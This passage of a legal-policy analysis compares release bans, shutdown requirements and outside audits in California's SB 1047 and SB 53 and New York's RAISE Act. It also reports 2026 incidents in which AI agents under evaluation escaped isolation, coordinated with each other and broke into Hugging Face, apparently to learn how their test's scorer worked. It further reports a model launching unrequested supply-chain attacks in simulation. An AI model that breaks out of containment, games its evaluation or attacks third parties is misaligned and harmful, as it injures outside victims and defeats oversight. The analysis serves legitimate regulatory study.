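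These conditions apply only when a person inflicts the harm. If a model acts on its own, the state only has to show that the developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled the damage. Print B made it harder to prove a risk that people would misuse a model than a risk that the model would cause harm on its own. This may reflect a judgment that criminals, rather than toolmakers, should answer for crimes. But it weakened the ban in the bioweapon case, which supporters of these bills had cited most often to justify it.

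### How each ban ended

SB 1047's ban disappeared with the rest of the bill when Newsom vetoed it, criticising it for targeting models by cost and size. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had opposed the whole bill. When the committee explained its June 2024 amendments, it quoted the California Chamber on developers' uncertainty. Before the amendments, the bill exempted any model whose developer could give reasonable assurance, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a company cannot test a model that it has not trained. The committee agreed that the sequence was confusing and deleted the exemption, which left every frontier model subject to the ban.

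Wiener did not include a ban in any version of SB 53, probably because the bill needed the signature of the governor who had just vetoed one. This explanation is inferred from the sequence of events and does not show whether anyone asked him to leave a ban out.

The evidence for New York is better. In December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that Hochul had sent back the RAISE Act with its text crossed out and replaced by something close to SB 53. A person familiar with the negotiations listed the release ban among the missing provisions. They also listed incident reporting, which the final agreement kept, so the account was either inexact or described an opening position. The account was correct about the ban, which does not appear in the chapter amendment, and Cooley also lists its removal among the main changes.

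Axios also reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging Hochul to follow SB 53 more closely. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say that pressure from technology companies and others led her to soften the bill. Neither article names a company that asked her to delete this clause, but SB 53 has no such ban, so any company that asked for California's law instead was in effect asking her to remove it.

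Hochul's stated reason was vagueness. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", though she did not single out the ban in that sentence. The complaint fits some other clauses well. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the original incident-reporting rule could be read to cover any increase in the risk of significant harm, however small. The complaint also fits the ban to some extent, because a company about to release a model would have no numerical threshold to check it against and would face large penalties if a court later found the risk unreasonable.

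Supporters mainly reply that courts apply reasonableness standards all the time. According to the section-by-section summary, tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care or pay for the foreseeable harm that results. In a statement on the New York State Senate's website, Gounardes made the same case in less legal terms, calling his bill a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" of the kind people expect from any company working on a potentially dangerous product.

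Negligence law also relies on a standard of reasonableness, but in a negligence case the accident has already happened, and the court can compare the defendant's precautions with those of others in an established trade. Under the release ban, a court might have had to judge the risk of a disaster that had not occurred, in an industry with few settled practices. Companies could reasonably worry about that. But the natural way to fix a vague standard is to add factors, examples or a safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised procedure, and Hochul and the sponsors deleted the standard instead.

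The amended law also retains terms that are just as open to interpretation. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, which Borgia observed gives companies flexibility to rule out risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. A court would have finally decided whether a risk was too great for release under the ban, but companies largely interpret the amended law's terms themselves when they decide what to assess.

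On a literal reading, print B was in force for eight days in March 2026, but Atleson had said beforehand that he did not think anyone in the state government was treating its effective date as real.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were being tested on their cyber abilities, and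 METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to work out how the test's scorer worked.

No release ban was in force at the time. Even if print B had been in force and the model had met its thresholds, the ban would not have applied. Running the agents was "use" of a frontier model, but the definition of "deploy" exempts use for evaluating a model, however well or poorly the developer contains the test. The ban governs the developer's conduct, and OpenAI was running an evaluation throughout, though one could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer evaluation. New York's safeguards duty would not have applied either, because developers had to meet it only before deploying.

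SB 1047 would have given the state more grounds to act. It exempted only reasonable evaluation, and an attorney general could have argued that a test was not reasonable if the agents could escape it and attack outsiders. The state would still have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is much more serious than an ordinary break-in. Section 22603(a)(8) might have been easier to use. It would have required developers, from before training began, to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and it made no exception for testing. A drafter worried about accidents during testing could borrow the word "reasonable" from SB 1047's exemption or add a containment duty that applies before deployment.

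Print B's separate requirement to report safety incidents could have applied to the break-in. Its definition of a safety incident includes a model autonomously doing something that no user requested, if this gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not the company has deployed the model. If the attack met that definition, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 72 hours of July 20, if not earlier. The attack would also have been evidence in a later case about the ban. If OpenAI had then offered the same model to customers or used it for ordinary work inside the company, it would have been deploying a model that it knew had escaped a test and attacked a third party.

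### The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous abilities. It was the first OpenAI model to do so. Two days later, the company began releasing it to selected organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and business customers to follow (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

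This was plainly deployment under print B, again assuming that the model met the thresholds. But OpenAI's rating is not enough to determine whether releasing Astra would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because the company rated what the model can do, whereas the ban concerned the risk from releasing it with safeguards in place. A Critical rating would have been strong evidence that the safeguards had to be very good. It would not have made the release illegal by itself, because neither bill tied its ban to a company's own capability levels.

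Print B's definition also leaves out most of the obvious danger. If a hacker directed Astra through an attack on a bank, the damage would not be a critical harm, however large, because the hacker was involved. If the hacker gave Astra one instruction and left it running for a week, a court might find no meaningful human intervention. But if the court still treated the hacker as the one who inflicted the harm, the state would then have to satisfy print B's causation clause.

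The risk that Astra would attack something on its own fits the definition better. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. In simulation, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such behaviour could satisfy the autonomous-crime part of the definition, with no human attacker to complicate causation. But the ban would have applied to the version OpenAI released, and the test used one without the classifiers. The state would also have had to show a realistic path from such attacks to 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

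On this evidence, print B would probably not have stopped the release. Print B would have let the attorney general challenge the filters and access limits in court as inadequate, and it would have made a release without them much riskier for the company. SB 53, the law that applied in September 2026, required OpenAI to publish summaries of its risk assessments but did not make the release depend on the results.

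SB 1047's ban would have covered more of the risk. Its definition of critical harm includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, whether the model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them. Such attacks would count even if a person directed them throughout. California's list of harms is therefore the better starting point for a release ban meant to cover models with Astra's abilities. New York's print B, although later and more precise, left out most of the cyber risk for which OpenAI gave Astra its rating.

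## Requiring the ability to shut a model down

A release ban can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does little about a model that turns out to be dangerous during training or after release. To cover those cases, SB 1047 would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a frontier model. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act includes this requirement. By September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, the governors of both states were discussing kill switches again.

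### What had to be stoppable

In the California Legislature's final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a frontier model and shutting off any frontier model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Counting unmodified copies as derivatives closed a gap in an earlier draft, under which a developer could copy its model onto other machines and treat the copy as exempt.

The bill did not define "promptly," specify how a company should build the switch, or set out when a developer had to use it. It did require the developer's safety and security protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down. Because the developer also had to implement the protocol as written, a company that promised to shut down its model if the model copied itself to an outside server, for example, would have broken the law by failing to do so. But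 the company chose the conditions, and could have chosen ones unlikely ever to occur.

Shutting down a model can also do damage. If a power company relied on one to balance its grid, an abrupt shutdown might cause a blackout, so the bill required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure "as appropriate" when shutting down a model.

The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down customers' models, which would let them stop a model if its developer could not or would not. It applied to computing clusters, defined as machines joined by a fast data-centre network that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing to train a frontier model, the operator had to check the customer's identity and be able to cut off any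 resources the customer was using to train or run models, including models too small to count as frontier models.

The drafting here was a little careless, because the bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping models but required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown of "resources". A drafter who reuses the clause should define "full shutdown" separately for operators.

The duty changed a good deal during 2024. The first row of the table comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, the second from the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the third from the final bill.

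| Version of SB 1047 | Developers with the duty | What cluster operators had to be able to stop | Court remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Those who could not rule out dangerous capabilities | A full shutdown "in the event of an emergency" | Shutdown and deletion, both named |
| June 2024, with the Assembly committee's amendments | All developers of frontier models | Resources used to train a frontier model | Shutdown and deletion, both named |
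| Final text, August 2024 | All developers of frontier models | Resources used to train or run any model under the customer's control | Injunctions and "any other relief" |

The Assembly committee's June amendments extended the shutdown requirement to every frontier model by deleting the exemption for models that developers judged safe in advance. They also narrowed which copies of a model the requirement covered.

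### Copies outside the developer's control

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off copies that other people run on their own machines. According to the Assembly committee, the shutdown requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing weights.

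By then Wiener had already tried to fix this once. The version before the committee in June excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated, which apparently meant a standard open licence that anyone can accept. The Chamber called the exclusions needlessly hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The first criticism was fair, because the definition covered every copy on a computer in the custody, control or possession of the developer or of a cluster operator. That included a copy that a stranger ran on a rented cloud server, and only the licence exception excluded it.

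The committee replaced the definition. Its staff explained that a developer could now build the switch into the hardware used to train or run a model, and that the new wording excluded derivatives beyond the developer's control. The staff told open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The new wording still had two flaws. It limited derivatives, but not covered models, to those the developer controlled. It also defined a shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so a developer could have argued that being able to stop one was enough. The final text applied the control limit to models too and changed "any" to "all". As a result, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer has no duty to be able to stop other people's copies of published weights, because those copies are not under its control.

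The evidence that critics accepted this answer is one-sided. The Chamber objected to the definition that the committee then deleted, so its complaint does not show what it thought of the replacement. The assurances that the problem was solved came from committee staff who favoured the bill, from the sponsors' side and from Consumer Watchdog, a supporter, none of whom spoke for open-weight developers. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* said in August 2024 that open-source models would not be subject to an emergency shutdown. Open-weight developers also had a reason to keep opposing the bill even if the new definition satisfied them, because the release ban still covered derivatives that other people had made by fine-tuning a published model. Opposition to the bill after June is therefore weak evidence of what critics thought of the shutdown clause.

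The exception also meant that the duty did not cover stolen weights, because a thief's copy is as far outside the developer's control as a downloaded one. The cluster operators' duty filled part of this gap. If a thief rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, the cloud company had to be able to cut the thief off, regardless of who had built the model. Nobody had to be able to stop a copy running on a few private machines, and no wording in a state bill could have changed that.

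SB 1047 also did not define "controlled". Suppose a developer licenses its model to a cloud company, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A court would probably find that the developer controls the model if the contract lets the developer withdraw it at any time, but the answer is much less clear if the licence is permanent. A new bill could settle this by covering any copy that the developer has the contractual or technical power to shut down.

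### Court orders to shut down or delete

The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down was separate from a court's power to order a shutdown. It applied to every frontier model developer even if nothing had gone wrong, while a court could act only after the attorney general sued.

In the March and June versions, the attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Deletion is much harsher than a shutdown, after which the company still has the weights and can restart the model. Under the bill's definition, a model would usually have cost more than $100 million in computing to make.

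The August 2024 amendments removed full shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies. Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill "no longer explicitly calls out full shutdown or deletion as remedies". That sentence appears under the heading of injunctive relief and concerns only what a court could order. The duty to be able to shut a model down stayed in § 22603(a)(2) of the bill that the legislature passed.

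The courts probably kept much of their power too. The final text let the attorney general seek an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Calvin describes the change as bringing the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court can grant an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. He calls that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". An order to stop running a dangerous model is an ordinary use of an injunction. An order to delete one is less certain, because the company could argue that the legislature had considered and removed that remedy. But the final text required harm or imminent risk for its main civil penalties and not for injunctions, so on its face the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a model before any harm occurred.

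A court order to shut down a model is more effective if the developer has already built a way to do so. The developer may be running thousands of copies of the model in several companies' data centres, alongside versions adapted for particular customers. Without a working shutdown procedure, the developer could take days to find and stop them all, even if it intended to comply.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

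SB 53 appears never to have included a shutdown requirement. None of the RAISE Act's four texts had one either, so Governor Hochul could not have cut it.

California's proposed shutdown duty did not become law because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener left it out of SB 53. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for targeting models by cost and size. That criticism applied to all of the bill's duties, so the veto is poor evidence that he objected to this one. The expert panel whose recommendations Wiener drew on for SB 53 probably did not ask for a shutdown duty, since the bill lacks one, but that does not show that the panel considered the question. The panel's June 2025 report and Wiener's statements about SB 53 may give a reason for the omission.

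The enacted laws could still bind a company to a shutdown plan if it chose to write one. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language account of New York's law, the published framework must explain how the developer responds to critical incidents. If a company promised there to suspend a model under stated conditions, that promise would bind it as its other commitments do, but a company that promised only to investigate would not be required to have the ability to shut a model down.

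### Kill switches after the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revived the idea in Congress first. On July 23, Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes more graduated controls than SB 1047 had. A company would have to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power or disable a single capability, as well as shut the model down completely.

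The federal bill also lets an official, instead of a court, order a shutdown. The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended behaviour by an AI caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights, whereas the early versions of SB 1047 let a court order their deletion. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they operate and offer to outside users through a hosted service. On that description, it would not cover a company that only published weights.

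Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do no more than the legal minimum. The Hugging Face attack gives his first objection some support, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it had ended. Neither an order nor a built-in switch would have helped unless someone had noticed the attack sooner, so a shutdown requirement is more useful alongside a requirement to monitor models during tests. Thierer's second objection applies less to SB 1047, because the bill also required reasonable care against critical harm, and a company with a working switch could still have broken the law.

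*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes proposals for kill switches for leaving unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. SB 1047 specified that the developer, acting alone or under a court order, would stop the training, models and derivatives it controlled, but it left the question of when a shutdown was justified mostly to the developer's own protocol.

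Hochul raised the idea on September 21, 2026, at a Manhattan news conference about putting the RAISE Act into effect. The summary attached to Spangler's (2026) *Newsday* article, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, overstates her proposal by saying the state "could also require" a kill switch. The article itself reports that the state could "investigate" one. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal also reports, in *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*, that Hochul would study whether the state needs an emergency shutdown mechanism beyond the current law. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) presents her suggestion as following California's lead, and Spangler reports that Newsom's recent proposals also include kill switches.

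Neither Spangler nor World Journal reports any legal basis for a New York requirement. The new state office can make rules, but one requiring companies to build a shutdown capability would go well beyond the law's publishing and reporting duties. Hochul seems to have had legislation in mind. According to World Journal, when asked whether she regretted the changes she had negotiated to the RAISE Act, she did not answer directly but said that the law could be stronger and that the next legislative session could act. The office must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, and it could propose a shutdown requirement there.

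The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the registration portal that the state had opened for developers by November and the law's existing duties, which do not include being able to shut a model down. The closest proposal in the legislature is Senate Bill S10731, which Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright call the RAISE Act 2.0. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, published on November 2, the bill would let regulators restrict certain computing activities when serious risks arise, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

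That power could act much like a shutdown order if regulators used it to stop a training run or cut off the computers running a model. But BKReader mentions no duty to build a shutdown capability in advance, so a company might be unable to obey such an order quickly. Adding SB 1047's § 22603(a)(2), with little change, would fill that gap. The bill BKReader describes was still before the Senate Rules Committee on November 2.

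## Requiring outside audits

Under the duties described so far, if a developer released an unreasonably risky model or never built a working shutdown procedure, the state would have depended largely on that developer to find out. An outside audit, in which an independent third party checks the developer's compliance, would partly address this. SB 1047 had an audit clause, as did the RAISE Act until shortly before the legislature voted, and SB 53 had one for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. None of the three clauses became law, but Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement of its own.

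### What the three clauses would have required

The table compares SB 1047's final text, print A of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate copy), and SB 53 with the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out for its July 16 hearing. All three versions required annual audits.

| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, print A | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
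| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the developer's duties under the bill | Compliance with § 1421, which included the release ban | Compliance with the developer's own safety protocol, and whether the protocol is clear enough to check |
| Auditor | A third party following state auditing rules | A third party following "best practices" | An independent auditor with experts in corporate compliance and in model safety |
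| Access | Unredacted material, as necessary | Unredacted material, as necessary | Everything produced to comply with the bill, and anything else reasonably necessary |
| Sent to the state | Redacted report; full report on request | Redacted report; on request, a copy with only the redactions that federal law requires | High-level summary within 30 days |
| Published | Redacted report | Redacted report | No report; anonymized information in the attorney general's yearly summary |
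| Start | January 2026 | When the act took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified, if later | January 2030 |

The most important part of an audit requirement is what the auditor must check. Suppose a developer's protocol promises that outside biologists will try to extract pathogen instructions from each new model before release. An auditor checking compliance with the protocol would ask whether the biologists did the work. An auditor checking compliance with a law like print A would also ask whether the resulting safeguards were good enough. An auditor checking the model's safety would repeat the tests or run better ones.

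SB 53's auditor would have had the narrowest job, reporting whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol. But the auditor would also have had to list every passage too unclear to check, which would have countered the incentive to write vague commitments. The enacted law doesn't require anyone to identify them.

Print A's auditor had a broader job because the audit clause covered "the requirements of this section", and § 1421 contained both the release ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. Read literally, the clause would have required the auditor to judge whether the company had released an unreasonably risky model. The same sentence in the amended RAISE Act would produce a much weaker audit, because the duties around it are now mostly to publish and report. A drafter who wants to restore the New York audit therefore has to decide which duties it should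 cover.

None of the clauses expressly required the auditor to test a model.

### Who may audit, and what they pass on

An earlier version of SB 1047 would have given auditors far more power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill in June 2024 as requiring developers, from 2028 onwards, to get a certificate of compliance before using a frontier model or offering it to the public. An auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued the certificate. The committee said this was not licensing, which was accurate in the sense that the issuer would have been a private firm, but the effect on a company waiting to launch a product might have been the same. The final text kept a yearly audit and state rules for auditors but dropped the certificate, so a bad audit could no longer hold up a release by itself.

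Print A didn't require auditors to be accredited. It called for an "independent audit" but didn't define independence, so a firm that also sold consulting services to the developer might have qualified. SB 53 didn't define independence either, but it required the auditor to employ or contract with at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with expertise in the safety of foundation models. The second requirement would have ruled out an accounting firm with no technical staff.

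The two clauses gave auditors similarly broad access. They differed more in who would see the finished report. Print A required the developer to publish the signed report "with appropriate redactions" and send the same version to the state's emergency services division. The division and the attorney general could each ask for a nearly complete copy. Under SB 53, the full report would have stayed with the developer, which had to keep it for five years. The attorney general would have received only a summary, exempt from public records requests, and could have used it in a yearly report that named no company.

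One advantage of SB 53 was that the auditor sent the summary straight to the attorney general, whereas print A left the developer to redact and transmit the report. SB 53 also required the summary to "fairly present" the outcome and set a penalty of up to $10,000 for auditors who broke the rules.

The start dates reflect different guesses about how quickly an auditing profession could form. Print A was to take effect 90 days after it became law, and a company already covered would have had to hire an auditor immediately. SB 53 allowed more than four years. The drawback of the longer wait is clear in hindsight, since the Hugging Face break-in and the release of GPT-6 Astra both happened in 2026, well before the first SB 53 audit would have taken place.

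### How SB 53 gained and lost its audit

SB 53 had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly privacy committee in July 2025. The committee added one, and its staff relied mainly on the report of Newsom's expert group. The group had argued that transparency alone was not enough, because companies can disclose only what they know, and developers could not fully understand the risks of a new and fast-moving technology by themselves. It cited the energy industry, whose internal documents had predicted lasting harms, and suggested that stronger outside assessment could have helped governments respond sooner.

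However, the committee's clause did not quite match the group's advice. The group distinguished assessments by a developer, by the developer's contractors, and by true third parties. It valued third parties for their numbers (thousands of people are willing to probe a model), their variety, and their freedom from "commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". It was describing researchers who test models for danger, whereas the committee's clause called for a yearly compliance check by a firm that the developer would "retain". A firm paid by the developer has commercial and contractual ties to it, so by the group's own distinction it looks more like a contractor than a third party.

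Staff also pointed to New York's RAISE Act. They called its audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, and took the act's passage as a sign of how important auditing might be. Their footnote links to print A, but the New York legislature had removed the audit requirement five weeks earlier.

The push for audits seems to have come from the committee more than from Wiener. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions with its own audit requirement, and AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. On the day the committee amended SB 53, it also added third-party audits to SB 503, a bill on AI in health care, as the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) complained to Newsom in August. Wiener agreed to the SB 53 amendment, but there is little sign that his allies fought for it.

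On August 7, Encode (2025), the bill's other sponsors and a long list of supporters wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Their letter mentions the audit in one sentence of its summary, then names four recommendations of the governor's group that SB 53 carried out (safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection) but leaves out third-party assessment. The committee cares chiefly about costs to the state, which may explain the omission. Even so, a clause is easier to drop in negotiations when its supporters' main letter doesn't defend it.

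A later analysis from the California Legislature still lists the yearly audit from 2030, but the requirement was gone from the bill by September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in an analysis for its second hearing on September 11, listed the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Staff noted that the clause had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. They also softened their description of the bill, from giving "insight and scrutiny" into the development of models in July to giving "some insight and scrutiny" in September.

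The evidence of why the audit was cut is stronger for SB 53 than for the RAISE Act, because legislative staff gave the reason in writing at the time. However, their explanation covers a dozen changes at once and names no organisation. The group that best fits it is the Business Software Alliance (2025), which objected specifically to the audit in a letter of August 21, two weeks before the clause was removed. Its members then included OpenAI and Microsoft, but a trade association's letter doesn't show what each member wanted. EY, an accounting firm that might have sold such audits, was also a member.

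The evidence that the California Chamber of Commerce helped remove the audit requirement is weaker. It wrote a joint letter about the September text with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The objections that committee staff reproduced from it concern company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but not audits. The Chamber may have already got what it wanted on audits, or it may never have made them a priority. The groups' earlier letter is dated July 12, before the committee added the audit clause.

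### The objections and the replies

The most common complaint was that there were too few auditors. In a coalition letter against AB 1018, TechNet (2025) called the third-party AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy* (Miller, 2025) reported that month that only a handful of companies offered independent audits to makers of automated-decision tools. People who commented on the expert group's draft report in March 2025 had raised the same worry about evaluators of frontier models, and added that evaluators struggled to get access to the models.

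The committee replied that government should help create markets that serve the public when private demand does not. Few people will train to audit AI developers if no developer has to buy an audit, so a requirement with a distant start date gives firms a reason to prepare. Miller's headline makes a similar point.

Committee staff could have made a simpler reply, that a bill on automated decisions could cover a great many businesses, while very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. If ten companies qualified, two or three competent firms could manage the ten audits needed each year. However, an auditor with only three possible clients would depend on each for much of its income, so the small market is a better argument for strict independence rules than against the audit.

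The alliance next objected that no comprehensive set of standards existed for assessing an AI system, and that an auditor could hardly judge compliance with a safety protocol when the bill's own definitions were vague. This objection is strong against print A, whose auditor would have had to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. It is much weaker against SB 53, where the standard was the company's own document. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised requires access, patience and some technical knowledge, but not an agreed science of model safety. If the protocol was too vague to check, the auditor only had to report that.

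The objections about cost were more general. TechNet's coalition warned that audits would be a windfall for a few audit firms and raise prices for customers, and the CTA said that they would add significant cost to health AI. Neither was writing about SB 53's clause. The bill's revenue threshold was then $100 million, so an audit costing, say, $2 million would have taken 2% of the smallest covered company's revenue, which would hurt. At the final law's $500 million threshold, the same audit would take 0.4%, and $2 million is small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to the bill's July findings, frontier developers spend on models.

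Confidentiality is the objection a drafter should take most seriously. An auditor may see trade secrets, customers' personal information and perhaps the model itself, and the alliance argued that each transfer creates another place where information could leak. TechNet's coalition added that competitors or foreign adversaries might benefit. The July amendments to SB 53 exempted the auditor's summaries from public records requests and barred the attorney general from publishing trade secrets in the yearly report, so the alliance overstated its case when it claimed that the bill offered no protection for secrets in the summaries. But the clause did not require auditors to keep the material they handled secret, and it set no security rules for that material. Model weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and a clause could easily require auditors to examine them only on the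 developer's premises.

Finally, industry argued that companies could do the assessments themselves. TechNet's coalition called developers fully competent to do so, and the alliance preferred internal impact assessments and voluntary risk-management guidance from NIST, the federal standards institute. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The expert group answered that outside verification also helps careful companies, because it lets them prove that they follow good practice, may reduce their exposure in later lawsuits, and reveals competitors' shortcuts.

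The argument about capacity has since weakened. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after the attack. The company cooperated with the investigation, which was not a legally required audit, but it shows that outside experts can examine a frontier developer's systems in detail and report on them.

### What remains in SB 53

SB 53, the enacted California law, requires companies to describe their use of outside assessors in their framework and transparency report. A company that uses none can comply by saying so.

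The July version would also have required a developer that used outside assessors to publish how long they had worked with the model before release, how much access they had, whether they were independent, and any limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could say about it. An evaluator with two days and a filtered version of the model may find nothing, and a summary that mentions only the evaluator's involvement would still sound reassuring. A drafter who cannot get an audit requirement passed could try to restore these disclosures. They cost little, and the objections about scarce auditors and missing standards do not apply to them.

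### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, ten months after California's legislature passed SB 53 without an audit requirement. SB 315 appears to be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, and the requirement begins in 2028. It is the only measure adopted in 2026 dealing with auditors that compels an audit.

Illinois gave companies much longer to prepare for audits than print A would have, and about two years less than SB 53 would have. The delay probably made the clause easier to accept, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since SB 53's longer delay did not save its audit requirement. By the time SB 315 became law, companies had also spent half a year under SB 53 and had published frameworks that an auditor could check. Adding an audit to existing duties burdens a company less than requiring the same audit in a state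 with no duties at all.

That reading would favour passing a disclosure law first and adding verification later. It is an inference from the order of events, and SB 315's negotiators may have had other reasons. A state that copies the law should look first at what the auditor has to examine. Auditing a company against its own framework would roughly match the requirement California dropped, while auditing it against a legal standard of safety would go well beyond that.

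### SB 813, AB 1405 and the White House accord

California returned to outside audits in 2026 with SB 813, a bill about independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems. Before its final amendments, the bill included an AI Standards and Safety Commission and state-published standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One was an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Its definition of an AI auditor at that stage was broad enough to include universities and nonprofits.

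The August 24 amendments to SB 813 removed the commission and the provisions requiring the state to develop the standards. According to a letter from the Business Software Alliance, which welcomed the changes, the amendments also made clear that no developer has to engage a verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system.

In 2025 the alliance opposed SB 53's audit requirement partly because auditors had no uniform standards to apply. In 2026 it welcomed the removal of a plan for the state to write such standards. The two positions could be consistent, since the alliance had asked for professional standards like those accountants use and might reasonably prefer that industry or a national body write them. But if a legislature won't require audits until standards exist and declines to write them itself, the requirement may be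 delayed for a long time.

AB 1405, the companion measure, creates a registry of auditors. The registry may help developers and courts identify auditors, and a later law could require developers to hire only from it. By itself, AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also includes an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

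The accord still matters to the argument over state audits because companies that promised the president outside auditing can less easily call it premature. A state could hold signatories to that promise by requiring them to name their auditor, describe the scope of the work and publish the result. If a company wrote the accord's auditor into its frontier AI framework, California could already enforce that commitment.

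### Audits that exist only on paper

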